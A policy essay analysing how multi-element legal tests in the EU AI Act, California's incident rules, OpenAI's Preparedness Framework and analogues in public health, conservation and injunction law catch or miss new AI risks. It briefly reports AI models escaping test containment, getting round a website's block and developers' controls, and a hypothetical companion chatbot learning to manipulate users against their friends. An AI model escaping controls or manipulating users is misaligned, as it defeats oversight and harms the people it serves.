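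The Commission can also act on all of these cases under Article 55, which separately requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer can breach that duty without any serious incident. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or January, and that the Commission may treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The fine can be up to 3% of yearly sales. The research exemption is still an obstacle, but the Commission would no longer have to show that a cyberattack counts as one of the listed injuries.

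### The ban on manipulative systems

Article 5(1)(a) bans some manipulative AI systems outright. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim at "materially distorting" people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
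4. This causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to cause it.

The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. Since the third condition contains three facts (the distortion, the impairment and the changed decision), a strict count gives seven elements. But a single experiment might establish all three facts, so a drafter estimating how many cases the ban misses should assume closer to four or five elements.

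Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep subscribers, and the chatbot learns to cast small doubts on users' friends. Some users cut off a close friend as a result. The first condition is easy to prove, but the second is harder because "purposefully" suggests that somebody chose this technique, and nobody did. The guidelines help by extending the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The fourth condition is much better suited to new risks than SB 53's injury requirement, since evidence that harm is likely can exist before anyone suffers it.

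The third condition would be the hardest to prove for a new technique. Suppose 10% of similar people would have cut off a close friend that year anyway, and the chatbot raises the figure to 12%. An experiment would need about 3,800 users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Even if it succeeded, it would not show which users the chatbot had influenced. Of every 12 users who cut off a friend, 10 would have done so anyway, so the chance that the chatbot made the difference for any one of them is only 2 in 12, or 17%. With a million users, the chatbot would have changed 20,000 decisions, but a regulator who had to prove that it changed a named user's decision would fail in every case.

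The Act covers the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons", so a regulator could present the experiment as evidence about the users as a group. A drafter who wrote only "a person" would have unintentionally ruled out that argument.

There are good reasons to make this test hard to meet. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a looser ban might cover ordinary advertising. But usually only the company can run the experiment, and Article 5 does not require it to. American chemical law had a similar gap before 2016.

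### High-risk uses and the compute threshold

The Act allows high-risk uses of AI but attaches duties to them. An annex lists these uses under eight areas, including education, employment, policing and the courts. Under Article 7, as lawmakers adopted it in 2024, the Commission can add a use to the annex only if it meets both of these conditions:

- The system is for use in one of the eight areas.
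- It poses a risk "equivalent to, or greater than" the risk from uses already on the list.

The first condition can exclude a new risk however strong the evidence is. The companion chatbot probably falls outside all eight areas, so the Commission could not add it even if it proved the chatbot was more dangerous than anything on the list. The European Parliament and the member states would have to change the law to include it. They had a reason to keep that power, since otherwise the Commission could extend the Act to almost any software.

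The second condition depends on evidence. The Act gives the Commission eleven factors to consider, one of which is whether a use has already caused harm or serious concern. The Commission weighs them together, so a new use can meet the condition without a history of harm. The Act is less clear about which listed use the new one should be compared with. Matching the risk of the least risky one would be fairly easy, but matching that of a typical one might not be.

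Suppose a third of dangerous new uses fall outside the eight areas, and the Commission can show comparable risk for 60% of those inside them. It could then add 40% of all dangerous new uses. Even with perfect evidence, it could add only 67%. Adding the rest would require changing the areas.

Adding a use to the list may also have little effect for some time. Certain organisations must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a listed system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this duty now applies from 2 December 2027, not August 2026 as in the 2024 text.

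For general-purpose models, Article 51 replaces this kind of inquiry with a compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can work out how many operations a model will need before training starts, and nobody has to compare the model with anything or wait for it to cause harm.

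The threshold is less accurate because computing power measures the effort that went into a model, not the danger it poses. To allow for mistakes in both directions, the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold and lets a developer argue that a model above it is an exception. But Article 51 decides only which developers have duties. If a covered model attacks somebody, the incident still has to fit the list in Article 3(49).

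### OpenAI's five criteria

Developers also write conjunctive tests for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company measures in its models and what safeguards those abilities require. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | Effect on a new risk |
|---|---|---|
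| Plausible | A causal path from the ability to severe harm | Good theory may be enough |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Often hard, because nobody has built the tests |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Hard to estimate without a record |
| Net new | Harm that was not possible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Novelty helps |
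| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can undo | Excludes slow, reversible harm |

The product rule would probably be too pessimistic here, because the first and third criteria rest largely on the same account of how the harm would happen. Also, a new risk meets the fourth criterion more easily than an old one does, which is unusual for an element of such a test.

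The second criterion is the most troubling for new risks, since a lack of good tests can become a reason not to track a danger. OpenAI could fairly reply that it can't set a threshold for something it can't measure. The Framework also has a second tier, called research categories, for risks that don't yet qualify. In April 2025 these included models that act alone for long periods, copy themselves or undermine safeguards. The escapes of 2026 resemble the risks in that tier at least as much as they resemble ordinary hacking. Adding a second tier is a sensible way to make a test with several required elements less rigid, but it protects people only if a risk can move into the first tier before it causes harm.

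By contrast, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in the 2025 version of the Framework. It had been one of four in the first version, from 2023, and OpenAI rated its model GPT-4o as a medium risk on it in 2024. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the criteria, which concern a specific kind of severe harm. It added that many of the problems needed solutions across society, and that it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, its instructions for how models behave and its investigations of misuse.

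OpenAI had already measured persuasion, so measurement can't have been the main obstacle. The last criterion is a more likely one, because propaganda usually works slowly and voters can change their minds again. Severity is also hard to show, since many causes contribute to an election result or a riot. These are reasonable grounds for treating persuasion differently from a biological weapon, but weaker grounds for dropping it from the list, because a harm that builds up slowly can still be very large. Slow manipulation would also be difficult to prove under Article 5, so the company's test and the law could both miss it.

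*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the Framework in August 2026. The tracked categories were still in use in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This is weaker evidence that the five criteria were still in use, since a company can keep its existing categories while changing how it chooses new ones.

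*Managing frontier AI risk*, the rules OpenAI published in November, follows the stages of a model's life. It calls for containment during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. Containment doesn't depend on anyone having listed the right danger in advance, so it would apply even if a new risk didn't meet all five criteria. The criteria would still matter for safeguards that OpenAI applies only to tracked abilities.

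OpenAI also wants to shift the burden of proof to developers. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, it argues that they should have to produce structured evidence of safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Under such a release test, being unable to measure a danger would count against continuing. OpenAI describes fully rigorous safety cases as an aspiration, and it would still judge its own evidence unless an outsider had to agree.

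## Redrafting with alternatives: any one element, or enough of them

The simplest way to make a trigger test catch more cases is to require fewer of its elements. A drafter can let any one element trigger the duty, or require a minimum number, such as three out of four. The drafter can also list specific events that developers must always report and add a catch-all clause for anything the list leaves out. These changes suit duties to report or investigate, but in a release test they would make it easier for dangerous products to reach the market.

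### What each rule catches

Suppose again that a test has four independent elements, and that a decision-maker finds each one in 80% of real cases and wrongly finds it in 10% of harmless ones. If three elements are enough, a real case passes when the decision-maker finds all four or misses exactly one. There are four ways to miss exactly one, so the detection rate is

0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 82%

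In general, if at least *m* of *n* independent elements must hold and each has detection rate *d*,

detection rate of the whole test = the sum, for *j* from *m* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *d*ʲ × (1 − *d*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* elements from *n*. The false-alarm rate follows the same formula. The table applies it to 10,000 incidents, of which 1% are real dangers.

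| Elements required | Real cases caught | Harmless cases caught | Reports | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 41% | 0.01% | 42 | 98% |
| At least three | 82% | 0.4% | 119 | 69% |
| At least two | 97% | 5% | 615 | 16% |
| Any one | 99.8% | 34% | 3,504 | 3% |

Requiring three elements instead of four catches 41 more real dangers and adds only 36 false alarms. Requiring two instead of three catches another 15 dangers but adds 481 false alarms, and requiring one instead of two catches fewer than three more dangers and adds almost 2,900 false alarms.

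"Any one" is a better rule than two out of four only if missing a danger is more than 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm. A drafter who compared only the first and last rows would switch to "any one" once that ratio passed 58, even though two out of four is the best of these rules at that point.

Requiring fewer elements also narrows the gap between how often a test catches new risks and how often it catches familiar ones. With the earlier figures of 90% per element for a familiar risk and 60% for a new one, a test that requires all four elements catches new risks at a fifth of the rate for familiar ones. If any three are enough, it catches 48% of new risks and 95% of familiar ones, or about half the rate. If any two are enough, it catches 82% of new risks and almost 100% of familiar ones.

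### Linked elements and unequal ones

These gains shrink when the elements depend on the same evidence. In the version of the hospital example where all four elements rest on one record, that record survives in 80% of real cases. Suppose also that one harmless case in ten looks suspicious in every respect, so that each element wrongly appears to hold 55% of the time in those cases and 5% of the time in other harmless cases. On average, each element still appears to hold in 80% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones.

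| Elements required | Real cases caught | Harmless cases caught | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 65% | 0.9% | 42% |
| At least three | 79% | 4% | 17% |
| At least two | 84% | 9% | 9% |
| Any one | 92% | 26% | 3% |

The strictest rule now catches more real cases but produces about 90 times as many false alarms as before. Relaxing it to require only three elements now adds about 21 false alarms for each extra real case caught, up from less than one. If the elements were always all present or all absent, all four rules would catch 80% of real cases and flag 10% of harmless ones.

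Counting elements also treats them as interchangeable, which they often aren't. Under a three-out-of-four rule, the developer in the hospital example might have to report a serious injury that its system had nothing to do with, if the hospital's own mistake could happen elsewhere. The rule would still exclude a near miss, because an event with no injury fails both the injury and seriousness elements.

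The drafter can fix the first problem by requiring that the AI system was involved, plus any two of the other three elements. If the elements are independent, that rule catches 72% of real cases. It wrongly flags 7% of the cases in which a patient was badly hurt but the system played no part, compared with 12% under a rule requiring any three of the four. It doesn't fix the second problem, because that is a scope exclusion and fixing it requires a wider injury element.

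### Two out of four at the World Health Organization

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, contain a rule of this kind. According to *Global Public Health Security*, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an event within 24 hours of assessing it if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
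- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A few diseases, including smallpox and new subtypes of human influenza, skip the questions, and a single case is enough.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the four questions on 175 past events. An investigator answered them using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see those answers, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The rule caught 44 of the 46 that were, but it also flagged 80 of the 129 that were not, so only about a third of the events it flagged were of international concern.

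The detection rate is close to the 97% in the first table, but the false-alarm rate is 62% instead of 5%. If the elements were independent, each would have wrongly appeared to hold about 45% of the time. One reason is that the harmless events were hard cases, since all of them came from a published list of emerging diseases. Another is that two of the questions are vague. The investigator and the experts agreed on whether an event was serious only 50% of the time, and on whether it was unusual 58% of the time. They agreed far more often on international spread (81%) and on travel and trade restrictions (96%). When any two elements are enough, two loosely worded ones can satisfy the test by themselves, so a drafter should check which events would meet the loosest pair.

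The results for new hazards are encouraging. The rule missed only two of the 46 real events, so it caught at least 17 of the 19 that involved a new pathogen. One of the four questions is easier to satisfy when a hazard is new, which probably helps. But the experts scored events under the same four headings, so the study could not reveal a danger that none of the headings describes.

### Any one ground: endangered species

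The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, an inventory of species at risk. *Incorporating citizen science into IUCN Red List assessments* explains that a species counts as threatened if it meets at least one of five criteria. Broadly, these are a falling population (A), a small range (B), a small and shrinking population (C), a very small population (D) and a high calculated probability of extinction (E).

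*Abalones at risk*, an assessment of a family of sea snails, sets out the further conditions within criterion A. Assessors may rely on a decline they have observed, estimated, inferred or merely suspected, and one version of the criterion covers declines they project for the future. They must support the figure with at least one recognised kind of evidence, such as direct observation or an index of abundance. The version that requires the largest decline applies only if the causes of the decline are clearly reversible, understood and over. If any of these three conditions is in doubt, the species falls under another version, which requires a smaller decline, so uncertainty about the causes makes a species easier to list.

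When there is too little information to classify a species, it goes into a separate category, Data Deficient, so that it at least doesn't count as safe. An incident rule could likewise include an "undetermined" category that obliges the developer to keep investigating.

The US Endangered Species Act also uses alternatives, but only for the cause of the danger. The government must list a species that is in danger of extinction because of any of five factors: loss of habitat, overuse, disease or predation, inadequate regulation, or other natural or human causes. It decides on the best scientific and commercial data available, so it does not have to wait for better studies. But it must still find that the species is in danger, so a species with an obvious threat and an uncertain population can fail the test.

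*Analysing biodiversity and conservation knowledge products to support regional environmental assessments* describes a check of the Red List that compared the rate at which species moved towards extinction with the rate implied by criterion E. The two rates broadly agreed for the world's birds from 1988 to 2004 and for Australian species since 1750. But in the most endangered category, far fewer species died out than predicted, probably because conservationists concentrated on those species and saved many of them. Anyone who counts false alarms under an AI rule will have the same difficulty, because a warning that prevents a disaster can look mistaken afterwards.

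Some warnings come late. *Measuring Global Trends in the Status of Biodiversity* reports that by 2000 assessors had identified 128 genuine changes in the status of bird species since 1994, and that over the next four years they found another 17 from the same period. About 12% of the known changes were therefore identified late, even though birds are unusually well studied. For most reptiles, data on population size and trends don't exist, according to *Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated*. Three of the five criteria depend mainly on such data, so a little-known reptile has fewer ways to qualify than the "or" suggests.

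*A global ecological signal of extinction risk in marine ray-finned fishes* warns that criterion A may also raise false alarms by exaggerating the danger to fish whose numbers swing widely because of harvesting.

The value of having five criteria depends on how much they overlap. In trials of a similar list for ecosystems, *Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems* found that more than one subcriterion supported the result in 90% of cases. This overlap makes the result robust if some data are missing, but it also means a single subcriterion would have caught most of the same ecosystems. The trials included few poorly studied ecosystems, where alternatives would matter most.

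Threatened plants show much less overlap. In the assessments that *The use and misuse of herbarium specimens in evaluating plant extinction risks* examined, 78% of threatened species qualified under criterion B, 31% under D, and 6% each under A and C. These add up to 121%, so most species qualified under only one criterion and would not have been listed as threatened if the IUCN had required two.

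Alternative criteria can also give an earlier warning. *Models used for Red List assessments underestimate climate-related extinction risk* simulated species whose habitat moves as the climate changes, and found that they qualified for listing under criterion E too late to leave enough time to act, and later than they did through projected declines under criterion A. An earlier study found the opposite order. When meeting any one criterion is enough, a drafter doesn't have to know in advance which will give the earliest warning.

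### A list of events and a catch-all

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, has proposed a new definition for California in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, written in response to Newsom's executive order. Developers would have to report each of these events, whether or not harm followed:

- someone accesses, changes or copies unreleased model weights without permission
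- a model gets round its developer's controls
- a model carries out an autonomous cyberattack
- critical infrastructure suffers damage or disruption

They would also report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model materially contributed, if it involved one of the law's catastrophic dangers or automated AI research. The duty would no longer depend on the present thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, or on the involvement of a frontier model. It would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training.

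The Hugging Face break-in would qualify on two of the four grounds, and nobody would need to know how much computing power had gone into the models. It is less clear whether the Australian portal incident would qualify. The model got round a website's block rather than its developer's controls, and OpenAI could argue that this was too minor to be a cyberattack.

The catch-all is meant for such cases. Developers would have to report near misses, and any other incident that in their own opinion "bears materially on public safety, public health, or national security". The Institute argues that this doesn't leave developers guessing, since each only has to apply its own judgment. That answers the complaint about vagueness, but it makes the duty hard to enforce. To punish a developer for staying silent, the state would have to prove what the company believed, and a company can avoid leaving proof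 by not discussing the incident in writing. The Institute would require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to preserve the evidence for five years, which should help a little.

Finally, the Office of Emergency Services could add new kinds of incident by regulation. This is probably the best protection against a hazard nobody has thought of, because any list describes the incidents its drafters knew about. The legislature would need to grant this power explicitly, since the lack of such authority helped end the White House environmental council's rule on catastrophes.

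Herbosch and Bastians, writing about the EU, would extend reporting only to those near misses that indicate a material increase in the systemic risk a model poses. Their version would produce fewer reports than the Institute's, but it would again require the kind of judgement that makes California's deception branch hard to apply.

### A third possible answer

A rule can also include an option between requiring a report and requiring nothing. Gomez and colleagues used eight criteria to look for weaknesses in current laws. These criteria form a flowchart for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination, and the three possible results are escalate, alert or discard.

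An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause, and then whether some legal exclusion applies. The assessor then checks for events that justify escalation even without confirmed harm: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. If none of these has happened, the assessor groups the incident with others that share its root cause, then judges how severe the harm is and whether it is crossing borders. Severe harm that crosses borders leads to escalation, while a near miss leads to an alert if it exposes a weakness in other systems.

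Of the ten incidents tested, five led to escalation, two to an alert, and three to no action. One of those three was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The first question is still a required element, so doubt about it can end the inquiry even when the suspected harm is grave. Sending such cases to "alert" would be a natural improvement.

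They considered 27 possible criteria and rejected novelty, partly because it isn't enough by itself to justify escalation. But the WHO's rule shows that an element far too weak to be enough alone can still usefully count as one of two.

The middle answer makes a lenient rule less burdensome. In the first table, suppose that an incident with three or four elements requires a full report and one with exactly two requires only a short notice. The regulator then gets 119 full reports, 82 of them about real dangers, and about 500 short notices, 15 of them about real dangers.

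### Too many reports

The usual objection to all of these redrafts is that they would flood the regulator with reports. How serious this is depends on how long each report takes to handle. If an official can sort one in two hours, the 3,504 reports under "any one" would keep about four people busy for a year. At 20 hours each, the reports would occupy about 40 people.

Having more reports also makes it easier to overlook the one that matters. Suppose an official recognises 95% of the real dangers among the 119 reports that a three-out-of-four rule produces. To find as many real dangers under an "any one" rule, the official would have to recognise at least 78% of those among 3,504 reports, almost all of them trivial. If tired officials do worse than that, they will find fewer dangers under the "any one" rule. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues,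 rightly treats how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California has to make in applying its law.

Experience with the WHO's rule suggests that a high false-alarm rate doesn't always lead to too many notifications. Edelstein and colleagues thought the rate acceptable because governments were sending few notifications, but warned that it could become a problem if the number rose. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, surveyed the offices responsible for notification in 133 countries. Only 14 worried that early contact with the WHO would overburden the offices involved, and 95% of those who rated the rule called it always or usually useful. The same may not hold for AI, because governments rarely have an outbreak to report, while a large AI developer may run thousands of tests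 a week.

Some ongoing harms would trigger a lenient rule permanently. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered by harm across borders would always apply, while one that requires a distinct event never would. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the usual level and requiring a report when it changes abnormally, much as banks track losses from fraud. If the rate rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, about 200,000 more people would be affected, though no single conversation would stand out. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things.

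### Vague duties and defensive reports

A second objection is that broad wording leaves developers unsure what the law requires. The officials in Anema's survey partly shared this concern. Half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases, and about two-thirds wanted more worked cases for training. Edelstein and colleagues agree that the two vague questions cause needless reports, but also quote an earlier evaluation that called this flexibility "a major strength" against threats nobody can foresee. Combining a list of observable events with a catch-all gives up less clarity and flexibility than using vague wording throughout, because most incidents can be judged from the list alone.

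Critics also expect defensive reporting, in which companies report everything in the blandest possible terms to avoid a penalty for leaving something out. Evidence from public health suggests hesitation more than over-reporting. In Anema's survey, 28% of the offices feared that contacting the WHO early would attract needless media attention, and 18% feared needless restrictions on trade or travel. Two-fifths needed clearance from two or three people or offices before notifying anyone. Edelstein and colleagues add that officials who rely on their own judgement report less than the criteria require. Companies have similar reasons to keep quiet, but unlike governments reporting to the WHO, they can be fined, so defensive reporting may be more common among developers.

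Herbosch and Bastians propose a "safe harbor" that would protect developers from sanctions over incidents they report, or at least a promise from the European AI Office to treat developers that report everything as acting in good faith. Either would make developers less afraid to report but wouldn't stop them from reporting too much. To prevent that, the regulator needs a way to stop asking for reports that prove useless. The Institute's proposal would let California's Office of Emergency Services add categories of incident but doesn't mention removing any. A drafter worried about volume should allow both.

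## Redrafting with a single weighing of probability and harm

Even a rule that requires only two of four elements sets a separate threshold for each. A drafter can instead have the decision-maker estimate a single probability, that the danger is real, and let the required level depend on the stakes. A minor precaution against a grave danger then needs little evidence, while a burdensome one needs much more.

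### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a risk is real, *L* the loss from ignoring a real risk, and *C* the cost of acting when there turns out to be no risk. Ignoring the risk has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Acting is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

This is the earlier formula for standards of proof, except that the decision-maker applies it once, to the whole case.

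If four independent elements each look 70% likely, the probability that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If ignoring a real danger would cause 100 units of harm, the right decision depends on what the law would make the developer do.

| Duty | Cost if needless | Threshold | Justified at 24%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a report | 1 | 1% | Yes |
| Pay for an outside audit | 10 | 9% | Yes |
| Shut the system down | 50 | 33% | No |

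At a probability of 24%, any duty that costs less than about 32 is worthwhile. An official would impose none of the three duties if the whole test had to be more likely than not to be met, but would impose all three if that standard applied to each element separately.

Seriousness no longer has to be a separate element, because it is part of *L*. The rule can also cover an incident that hurt nobody. Suppose a model escapes from a test, and officials estimate a 1% chance that the same fault will later cause $1 billion of damage. If prompt notice would prevent a tenth of that damage, the report is worth $1 million on average, far more than it costs to write. Weighing can therefore fix some scope exclusions as well as compounding loss, as long as the statute counts future harm.

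### The Hand formula

The best-known legal rule of this kind comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident times the injury it would do:

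*B* < *P* × *L*

The threshold here is *B*/*L*, which is slightly stricter than *C*/(*C* + *L*). Hand counted the full cost of the precaution because an owner pays the attendant whether or not the barge breaks loose, while *C*/(*C* + *L*) counts the cost only when the precaution proves needless. For a shutdown costing 50 and a loss of 100, the threshold is 50% under Hand's formula and 33% under the other. The two agree if *L* in the second formula is the loss minus the cost of the precaution. The difference is negligible for a report that costs 1, but a drafter using this approach for shutdowns has to specify whether the precaution's cost is subtracted from the loss.

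### Injunctions and the sliding scale

Judge Richard Posner applied similar reasoning to preliminary injunctions, which are court orders that last until a trial can settle the dispute, in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986). A maker of surgical staplers had tried to drop its distributor. Posner wrote that a judge should grant an injunction only if

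*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*d

where *P* is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, *H*ₚ the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and *H*d the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge agrees. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning can therefore get an injunction if refusal would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as granting it. The judge can add harm to outsiders on either side.

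Posner couldn't put numbers into the formula even in that case. The distributor was holding unsold staplers worth between $10 million and almost $30 million, but might have resold them at a discount, and the injunction might have helped push the maker into bankruptcy. Posner presented the formula as a summary of the factors judges already considered, not as a new standard. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* nevertheless called the project "an abomination in theory and practice". That complaint is fair if a judge pretends to have measured the harms, but weaker if the judge uses the formula to see that a case with a 40% chance of success can deserve protection.

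Most American courts instead require four elements. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show likely success at trial, likely irreparable harm, a balance of hardships in its favour, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off southern California, which they believed was injuring whales and dolphins. The Navy replied that 40 years of training there had produced no documented injury. The groups argued that injuries to beaked whales might go unnoticed because the whales dive very deep. Lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm when the rest of the case was strong, but the Supreme Court ruled that this was too lenient.

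The Navy won because the Court thought its need for training clearly outweighed the harm to wildlife, so the stricter element didn't decide the case, though it could decide others. A 60% chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 6, and a 10% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 100, yet only the first harm is likely. A fixed threshold on the probability of harm excludes improbable disasters, however large. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, preferred a sliding scale, on which a very strong case could make up for less certain harm.

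The Ninth Circuit kept part of its sliding scale in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), in which an environmental group wanted to stop loggers from clearing burnt trees on about 1,650 acres of a Montana forest. The court held that a plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the law can still get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favour and the other two elements are met. So a plaintiff with a lot to lose needs a less certain legal case, but must still show that irreparable harm is likely. The Forest Service had estimated that delay would cost the government up to $16,000, or $70,000 if it deterred every bidder. If wrongly allowing the logging would do $1 million of harm and wrongly stopping it would cost $70,000, a single weighing of probability and harm would favour an injunction whenever the plaintiff's chance of being right was above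 about 6.5%.

Other courts read *Winter* more strictly. Lynch, in *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law*, criticises a minority of appeals courts for abandoning the sliding scale because of remarks that weren't necessary to the Supreme Court's decision. The Supreme Court's later decisions lean towards separate elements but don't settle the question. In 2024 it held that judges must apply all four elements to requests from the federal labour board, rather than a lighter two-part test. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* explains that courts now presume Congress wants the traditional test whenever it lets them grant preliminary injunctions. A drafter who wants judges to weigh probability against harm should therefore say so in the statute.

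Two cases from 2026 concerned stays, which suspend a lower court's order during an appeal. In *Trump v. Cook*, about the President's attempt to fire a Federal Reserve governor, the Supreme Court required the government to show every factor and refused the stay because it had not shown the first. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Justice Jackson thought the balance of hardships would have been enough to decide the case. In *Trump v. California* (2026), the Court stayed an injunction that a group of states had won against an order on elections. It found that the trial court probably had no power to hear the states' challenge, partly because the injury they feared depended on several uncertain steps. For example, the Postal Service had to propose a rule, adopt it, and word it in a way that hurt the states.

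The Ninth Circuit still uses its sliding scale. In *Whitfield v. Mullin* (2026), an unpublished decision from May, the court revived a disabled customs employee's request to work from home because the trial judge had required too strong a legal case. In a published June opinion rejecting an injunction for federal unions, the Ninth Circuit (2026) also treated "serious questions" as an alternative to likely success.

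### A different threshold for each disease

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), used data on the burden of different diseases to put numbers on the harm from approving a useless drug and the harm from rejecting a good one. They then looked for the false-positive rate that would minimise the expected total harm.

For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best error rate was roughly a quarter, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was a little over 1%. A single threshold for all diseases was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. The two-trial rule, which multiplies the error rates, would be even stricter for both. The results also depend on the share of candidate drugs that work, because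 a lenient threshold is more dangerous when that share is low. Because this is a release test, grave illness is a reason to loosen the rule, whereas under a trigger test for AI, grave danger is a reason to act on less evidence.

### Risk thresholds for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how developers and regulators could use risk thresholds. A *risk threshold* sets how likely a given harm may be before someone has to act, while a *capability threshold* sets what a model may be able to do. Risk is what people care about, but it is harder to measure than capabilities or computing power.

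Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers can support such figures with long records and tests of individual parts, which AI developers mostly lack.

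Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommended using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables a biological attack, and expects 20 people a year to try. The model must then give each of them no more than about a 1 in 200,000 chance of success, and evaluators can work out which abilities would push the chance above that limit. The number of attempts is a guess, but critics can now see it and dispute it.

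Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording let them define these thresholds by capabilities instead of probabilities. The main rules since then mostly don't require probability thresholds either. The EU's Code of Practice, from July 2025, has developers define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and lets them add estimates of the risk itself. California's SB 53 and OpenAI's 2025 framework both specify how severe a harm must be, but not how probable.

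A numerical threshold would help with California's deception branch, which doesn't specify how large an increase in risk must be to qualify. The safety cases that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 would also need such a threshold, or some substitute, because evidence can show only that a risk is below a certain level.

### How the bias can return inside the estimate

Without the separate thresholds, an analyst must still estimate the probability of harm, *p*. If the analyst breaks *p* into stages and multiplies their probabilities, a new risk can look negligible for the same reason that it failed the old test.

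Fourth Circuit judges argued about this in *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent* (2025), in which a panel overturned an injunction that kept staff of the Department of Government Efficiency out of agency records. Judge Julius Richardson wrote that the plaintiffs had a "multiplicative problem" because they needed to win on several independent issues. A plaintiff with a 75% chance on each of five such issues has only a 24% chance of winning the case.

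In *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), the full Fourth Circuit disavowed that reasoning by nine votes to six. Judge Toby Heytens doubted that judges could tell a 75% chance from 70% or 80%, and noted that the panel had never defined independence. He also asked how a judge could find the precise probability of an outcome on a novel legal question. Richardson replied that judges need not always use numbers, but that cases with many issues are harder to win because the chances multiply.

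Richardson is right about the arithmetic, and Heytens is right that the inputs are rough. Multiplying five issues at 70% each gives 17%, and five at 80% each gives 33%. But a third opinion, by Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, suggests a better approach than either of theirs. He described a lawyer deciding whether to take a case with a likely verdict of $150,000 and costs of $65,000. The case is worth taking at a 90% chance of success but not at 50%, while a likely verdict of $3 million would make it worth taking even at 50%. This lawyer multiplies, but accepts a lower probability when more is at stake. Multiplying mainly causes problems when the threshold stays at 50%. By Posner's formula, a plaintiff with a 24% chance should get the injunction if refusing it would do more than about 3.2 times as much harm as granting it.

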